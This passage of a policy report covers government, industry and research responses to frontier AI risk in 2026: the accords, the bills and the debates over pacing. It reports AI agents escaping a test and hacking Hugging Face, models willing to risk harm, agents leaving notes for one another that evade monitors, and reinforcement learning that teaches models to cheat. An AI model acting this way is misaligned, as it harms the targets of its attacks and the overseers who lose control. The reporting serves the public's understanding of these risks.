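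Biological weapons are a particular concern because defence is slow. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines and still leave defenders behind. In cybersecurity, attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI, so it is more plausible that defence will keep pace.

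The risk of misuse is easier to defend on present evidence because it doesn't depend on an AI having its own goals or on an intelligence explosion. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 12% over five years, Rai reports. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable harm, so Amodei's botnet would qualify on financial losses alone.

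Concentrated power is a danger even if every safeguard works. A country with a modest military lead could use an intelligence explosion to make that lead decisive, and its rivals might attack first to prevent this. Over a longer period, a leader who replaced officials and soldiers with AI would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. Better alignment would not prevent this if the AI were aligned with that leader.

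A laboratory that keeps its most capable model internal to prevent misuse also gives its leaders an ability that nobody else has. OpenAI's limits on Astra's hacking skills are a mild example. Outside evaluators can at least tell the public that such a model exists, if their agreement with the company allows it.

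## How governments have responded

By early December 2026, few governments had taken the power to order frontier AI companies to test their models, admit inspectors or stop work. The most important government without such powers was that of the United States, where most of the leading laboratories are based.

### The American refusal to slow down

Trump quickly rejected the idea of a slowdown. By 14 September, two days after Amodei called for one, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported. Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order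 and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

These remarks have no legal force, but a president can veto a bill. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. A binding federal law will therefore probably need Trump's signature for the next two years.

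### The White House Accord

The administration does accept that companies need better controls. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text, in which each company promises four layers of control:

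1. Internal controls to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and to fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of them and make sure that someone deals with the problems.

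The accord addresses weak monitoring and containment, and it covers training as well as released products.

The weak point is the phrase "operating as intended", because the company decides what it intends. If a laboratory set its monitor to raise an alert only when an agent connects to the internet, an auditor could confirm that the monitor works as intended even though it ignores agents that leave notes for one another. A common standard would help, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* says the accord does not establish a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies promised instead to meet and work out standards among themselves. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or to stop work after a bad one.

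Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Zuckerberg, who had resisted calls for an industry-wide slowdown, welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step". He could sign it alongside Amodei because it does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

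The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), sees the accord as a step away from Trump's June order, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. The firm notes that the president described the new approach as corporate "self-policing". On the day he signed the accord, he told officials to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, who are due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (by about the start of February 2027).

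### Talks with China and limits on chips

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel addresses the danger that one country will mistake an accident for an attack. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected the American government. The channel could help in such a case, but only once the developer knows what its agents have done and tells its government.

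The talks do not bind either country to slow down. Amodei's plan for pacing relies partly on chip restrictions, and the administration has sent mixed signals about them. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia said it later halted H200 shipments to China.

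On 16 November the department tightened one rule to address a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Unlike the accord, export rules are legally binding. Leaders of both parties in the House want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal under discussion would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Chip restrictions may be the part of Amodei's plan most likely to become American law soon, but on their own they would not make any American laboratory more careful.

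### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France held a video meeting with about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting "Paris Call for AI Safety and Security". According to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), the heads of ten companies also signed, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face.

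Canada and the other signatories of an international declaration on AI wrote that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact", as BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They agreed to develop a common way to evaluate models, make developers accountable, and share early warnings of serious incidents. Under the declaration, developers should disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, allow some independent testing, and be able to shut models down.

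These commitments address two of the shortfalls behind the leaders' warnings. Common tests would make it harder for a company to choose an easy one, particularly if the results were public. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that evaluations should cover loss of control as well as malicious use, and that the less sensitive results should go into a public directory. Early warnings would help other companies look for the same fault, as OpenAI's disclosure helped Anthropic, but a company can't warn others about an incident it hasn't noticed.

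The French presidency gave no timetable and no penalties for breaking the commitments. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, according to the news site Arab48, as did the leaders of Britain and Japan, whose countries were not among the first signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute, and he plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

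By 23 November Macron was claiming the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He also argued that companies should have to accept the principles before they can sell in a market. That requirement would give the pledge force, because no large developer would want to lose the European market. But the European Union makes most of the rules for its single market, and Arab48 reported that the list of participants in Macron's meeting included no official EU representatives.

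### The United Nations summit in Barbados

In September, Altman and Amodei urged world leaders to cooperate on AI, and many leaders were already worried. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the UN General Assembly's main week of speeches this year, up from three in 2017 (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). He also pointed to Norway and Finland's call for control of frontier models, which 32 countries and the European Commission had signed.

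On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. They called on countries to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks, which Guterres wants within a year. Business Standard reported that the framework would include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported that Guterres worried about a "race to the bottom" on safety standards. He also said he was concerned that power was moving from governments to a small number of companies and individuals.

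Guterres wants national systems that work together, without one set of rules for the whole world. The framework would not be a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described the hosts' declaration as a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. A framework without the two leading AI powers could still help other countries, but it would do much less to stop an American or Chinese laboratory from building a dangerous model.

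Mottley thought a laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also wanted her government to make an off switch a condition of buying AI. Barbados might be able to negotiate such a switch for its own systems, but it would not stop an agent attacking from a computer abroad.

Poor countries have particular reason to worry about such attacks. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI skills and infrastructure with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung reported that the summit declaration named no donors.

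### Binding law in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. From August 2026, the European Commission can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and restrict a model's availability in Europe. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

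These powers address outsiders' dependence on the company for evidence. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. A laboratory could therefore argue that much of what it does with an unreleased model falls outside the Act, even if agents built on that model later attack a European company.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law holds developers to commitments they might otherwise drop, although they still write most of those commitments themselves. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce*, and Illinois has a similar law, SB 315.

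The White House has tried to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge them and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides some state laws when they conflict. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

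Political pressure can work even without that authority. In February the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back.

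### Two bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would go much further than these state laws. It would apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels of duty, depending on the developer's size.

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to follow a published safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and report catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Developers at the top level, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a government-licensed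 outside organisation that could see unredacted records at any time.

The bill would give outside assessors a way to seek a binding order, which embedded evaluators lack. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The company would still choose and hire its assessor, although Congress's auditors would report each year on how independent the assessors are.

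The assessor would judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This principle is sensible but could be very hard to apply. If a company expected its model to help cure several diseases, the assessor would have to decide how large a chance of disaster those cures would justify. Two honest assessors could give very different answers, and the company's forecasts of the benefits would probably be optimistic.

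Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

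| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who could order a stop | Secretary of Commerce | Department of Homeland Security |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Cost over $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million the previous year |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Not covered |
| Grounds for an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident outside structured testing |
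| Highest fine for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have covered the attack that came just before it, because OpenAI's agents got out during a test and most of the activity came from a model OpenAI had not offered to anyone. The Act's revenue test might also exclude a new model during its first months on sale, when people know least about it. The model would have no earnings from the previous year unless regulators counted it as part of an older product.

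The FRONTIER Act fits the July attack better because it covers internal use and requires developers to report loss of control as an incident. But its emergency power depends on a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, and the Hugging Face attack caused nothing close to that. To use that power, the Secretary would have had to argue that the same agents might soon do something far worse, a forecast much like Amodei's.

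The ordinary fine under the FRONTIER Act is up to $1 million per violation per day. A developer that has spent $10 billion over three years has averaged about $9 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would raise its daily costs by about 11%. A company in a close race might pay that to avoid a delay. The $10 million fine for defying an emergency order would more than double the developer's daily costs, and wilful defiance would also be a crime.

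The two bills might conflict if Congress passed both as introduced. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through Commerce Department orders, but the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a separate power.

Neither bill had become law by early December. Representative Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's lead Republican sponsor, said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that related AI bills might reach a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before the session ended. Bills that don't pass by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them in January.

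### Whether federal law would override the states

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the summary from Trahan's office named existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI.

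Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

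If the federal law gave a company 15 days to report an incident and a state gave it only three, the July version would override the state's deadline, while the revised version would leave it in force. If the state law had a three-day deadline but applied to fewer companies, it would be less clear whether it counted as stricter, and a court might have to decide.

Technology companies prefer a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads an industry trade group, told a panel on 1 December that different state requirements are costly, especially for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This concern is reasonable for AI law in general but weaker for frontier safety, because very few small businesses train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer can probably afford to follow the strictest state's rules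 everywhere.

At the same event, Fiefia argued for letting states experiment. An earlier House draft would have frozen many state laws on how companies build AI models, and he called the freeze's three-year length "a lifetime in AI". He accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he and Schruers may be closer on frontier models than on AI in general. They disagree most about what should happen while Congress has not passed a law.

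Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will press for frontier safety legislation, but describes its scope and timing as uncertain under a Republican president. Voters may push both parties towards a deal. In one exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though many of them may have been more concerned about electricity bills than about AI agents escaping human control.

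### Investigations and hearings

Investigators can sometimes compel a company to answer questions even where no law requires it to make its models safe. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into the attack. Both inquiries could reveal how much the companies knew and when. Outsiders now learn this mainly from the companies' own reports.

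On 5 October the New York City Council heard from laboratory representatives and recently departed employees, according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*. A city has little power over how a company trains a model, but a public hearing lets former employees contradict their old employers in person.

In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called on 14 September for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. A week earlier, the government's update on AI policy had listed no bill on frontier AI. Burnham has since promoted international standards, but neither the committee's recommendation nor the UK AI Security Institute's November letter requires him to legislate.

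The most forceful inquiries may come from the US Congress after Democrats take control in January. Senator Ed Markey joked that Democrats would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas, and Lau and colleagues report that companies' disclosure of safety incidents is on the party's agenda. House members from both parties have launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus has no subpoena power, so it will have to rely on its members' contacts in the companies and the government.

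## How researchers and critics have responded

In his November essay, Amodei asked for more than the American government had agreed to, but some researchers thought this was far too little. Others object that AI companies shouldn't write their own rules, doubt that a catastrophe is likely, or doubt that anyone can measure AI progress well enough to slow it down.

### Critics who want a much longer slowdown

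The AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit that Kokotajlo runs, replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) called the essay a step in the right direction and supported compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He mainly disagrees with Amodei about how long alignment research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of it could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks learning to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) will take many years, even with AI's help. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a long enough slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

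Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while diplomats negotiate, partly to show the Chinese government that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

His group also modelled how much time Amodei's measures would gain. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up. The six-week delay in pre-training gains only two or three days, presumably because other research continues. These are medians with wide uncertainty. The first estimate is generous because it applies the wait to every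 small improvement from January 2027, yet two months is still only a sixth of the extra year that Amodei hopes for.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a worldwide halt. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, slowing the race would only delay that outcome. But their conclusion requires confidence that alignment will fail. Pachocki's admission that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise is a better reason to seriously doubt that alignment will succeed than to be certain it will fail.

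Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objects to the strategy behind Amodei's essay. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. But Anthropic also builds ever more powerful models, which encourages its rivals to do the same. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

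Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. If he would, they disagree mainly about diplomacy, and if not, about how dangerous AI is. Mowshowitz also says Amodei has not explained why he thinks Anthropic can build powerful AI safely or how the company would notice if it couldn't.

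The concern about China may also be weaker than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its developers could not follow American ones so closely. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to copy, so the United States might keep much of its lead without an agreement. This supports Amodei's position more than Lifland's, because even a 14-month lead would allow only about one extra year of alignment research.

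### Critics who don't want companies to write the rules

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Karpf thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, because they would make other companies do what it already does, and Anthropic would revise them if they got in its way. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because of competition, which gives this view some support.

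Karpf worries about embedded evaluators' career incentives as well as their limited access and lack of legal power. An evaluator at Anthropic might do much the same work as the company's engineers for a fifth of the pay, and Karpf expects such people to end up applying for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. The comparison is imperfect because Enron paid Andersen, whereas METR took no payment for its Hugging Face investigation, but the hope of a job could also make an evaluator lenient.

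Karpf would prefer the government to use the powers it already has. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Two weeks later, an official confirmed that the agency was investigating several of them.

Experts, analysts and former government evaluators made similar criticisms to the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). They said the companies appeared to want public favour and control over their own safety rules, at a time when both needed money ahead of planned share listings. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the focus on existential risk draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI, which is "already used to kill people". The story also lists uncontrolled hacking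 among the subjects the companies would rather avoid. That example is less convincing, because Amodei based much of his September argument on the Hugging Face attack.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its pause in training. But a company can sincerely want regulation and also want to write the rules itself. Amodei's November proposals are a stronger reply. They would let regulators block Anthropic's own training runs and leave the company exposed to stricter state laws and lawsuits, which a company that only wanted convenient rules would have little reason to ask for.

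### What companies gain and lose by warning

Anthropic's business rivals have also accused it of self-interest. BusinessToday's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* quotes Nvidia's Huang as saying that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it". It also quotes a leaked memo, attributed to OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, that called Anthropic's message "built on fear". Both critics have their own interests, since Nvidia profits when more companies build AI and OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers.

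A warning can help or hurt the company that gives it, depending on who is listening.

| Audience | What the company could lose | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Confidence, if they expect delays and strict rules | A reputation for having the most powerful models |
| Lawmakers and investigators | Freedom to operate; its admissions may become evidence | A say in the rules |
| Competitors | Time, and secrets it publishes to support its case | Rules that cost newcomers more than they cost it |
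| The public | Trust in AI products | A reputation for honesty; less attention to other harms |
| Staff and recruits | People who conclude that they should leave | People who want to work for a careful company |

Some of these sacrifices are real. OpenAI held back a model and interrupted training, and Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or a good part of its lead. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. The gains are harder to measure. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced its latest delay, though perhaps for other reasons. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta and a fierce critic of Amodei, called the talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

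A warning is weaker evidence when the company has a strong motive to issue it, but it may still be true. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's monitoring is seriously inadequate. If it is, the company has a 90% chance of issuing a warning. If the company would have a 60% chance of issuing the same warning even with good monitoring, because of the publicity, the warning raises the outsider's estimate only to 60%. If the chance of a warning with good monitoring were 10%, the estimate would rise to 90%.

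Outsiders have their own evidence for many of the shortfalls. Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, and the UK AI Security Institute measured the weakening of monitoring in its own tests. The companies' motives matter more for claims outsiders can't check, such as Amodei's forecast of a catastrophic attack within 6 to 12 months. They also matter in choosing a remedy, because companies can use a real danger to argue for rules that mainly hurt their competitors.

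### Doubts about the catastrophe

LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, doesn't share their fears. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the year's incidents were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do", but in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes built by companies that often don't understand cybersecurity.

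LeCun is largely right about the sandboxes. But nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic at first explained its own incidents much as LeCun does, then later concluded that its models had been willing to risk real harm.

According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, LeCun instead fears that big technology companies will shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors. Like Amodei, he has a commercial interest, because he has just founded one such competitor, AMI Labs, but that doesn't make either of them wrong.

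Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, takes the incidents more seriously but doubts that they lead anywhere near extinction. He wasn't surprised that a persistent model, copied a thousand times and told to hack, did so in unexpected ways. On a ChinaTalk podcast in September, he said that going from Hugging Face to hacking a bank was no great leap, but that human extinction was "a very, very big jump". Banks are good at spotting fraud and restoring the money. Many kinds of damage can be reversed if somebody notices in time, which is a useful objection to treating every incident as a step towards disaster. The objection applies less to attackers who can stay hidden, or to a biological weapon.

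Jasmine Sun, a writer on the same podcast, thought the incident also mattered because many journalists had dismissed talk of deceptive or cooperating AI as speculation, or as something that happened only in artificial tests. In this case, a company lost control of its agents and they attacked a real target.

The most developed alternative to the laboratory leaders' view is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on how people and institutions adopt it, rather than something like a separate species. They still consider AI important, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said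 that existential threats were a valid concern. But he expects the effects of new capabilities, good or bad, to take decades because there are so many bottlenecks along the way.

In November, after the year's incidents, they restated this position with a colleague, Rishi Bommasani, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). In it, they announced a research organisation to study these bottlenecks and the prospects for recursive self-improvement. They still think that human and organisational change will limit the speed of transformation more than AI capabilities will. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part and much more emphasis on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

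Their argument is strongest for economic change. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to buy it, test it, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a smarter model doesn't shorten all of those steps. An AI agent attacking the hospital's computers needs none of them. Slow change may even help the attacker, because an organisation that takes years to adopt a useful tool may also take years to replace insecure software. This strengthens the case for resilience, but it also means bottlenecks protect less against the attacks Amodei describes than against sudden mass unemployment.

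Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust numerical forecasts of doom. *At a glance* lists their main essays, including one from 2024 that calls probabilities of existential risk from AI "too unreliable to inform policy". The same objection would apply to a confident estimate that the risk is close to zero.

### Whether anyone can measure the frontier

On the podcast, Lambert also raised a practical objection to pacing. He argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Limiting the speed of AI progress requires a way to measure it, and the obvious measures are failing. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the longest tasks Claude Opus 4.6 could usually complete at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

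METR's later estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing has a similar problem. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the central figure was about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. To restore the earlier pace, a regulator might have to cut the rate of progress by anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of what might slow further acceleration, so outsiders cannot check it.

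In November Pachocki proposed an answer in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants laboratories to track how well a model predicts text after pre-training. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position *i*, then its average loss, or log-perplexity, over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reported that OpenAI measures its models' prediction loss, where lower is better, on a snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76, at which point OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token (its geometric mean) rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent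 model.

Pachocki expects further surprising abilities at scores of around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree on limits that none of them will cross until they reach a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring. He set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI did give up some secrecy by publishing its scores, which show competitors where it stands.

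Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but warned that loss does not reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the results for four of OpenAI's models.

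| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects companies to game a single target. If they could not improve pre-training, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's larger models also had lower misalignment scores in its automated tests, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, though Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of being evaluated complicates this result.

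Laboratories' scores are also not directly comparable, Microsoft's AI chief says, according to PYMNTS. One problem is that laboratories may divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on a test passage that none of them had used in training. Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's published curve is an artefact of measurement, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

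Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they also leave a gap, because a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models as training becomes more efficient. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, some far fewer. The FRONTIER Act in Congress uses 10²⁶ as its threshold for deciding which models it covers.

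Kaplan would combine several measures: capability benchmarks run after all training is complete, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, records of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators, and a waiting period before a new model helps build the next. A company would find it harder to game all of these than one number, but regulators would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results.

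Lifland would prefer to cap the total computing power that companies use for AI research and development. This avoids some of the problem, because a regulator would count chips and hours instead of judging how capable each model is. More efficient methods would still let companies do more under the cap, so the regulator would have to keep lowering it. Lambert's objection therefore means that a government can't set a precise speed limit for now, but it could still slow development without knowing exactly by how much.

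### What AI researchers as a whole think

The people who speak publicly about AI risk may not be typical of the field. The research group AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the group's October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of those contacted took part.

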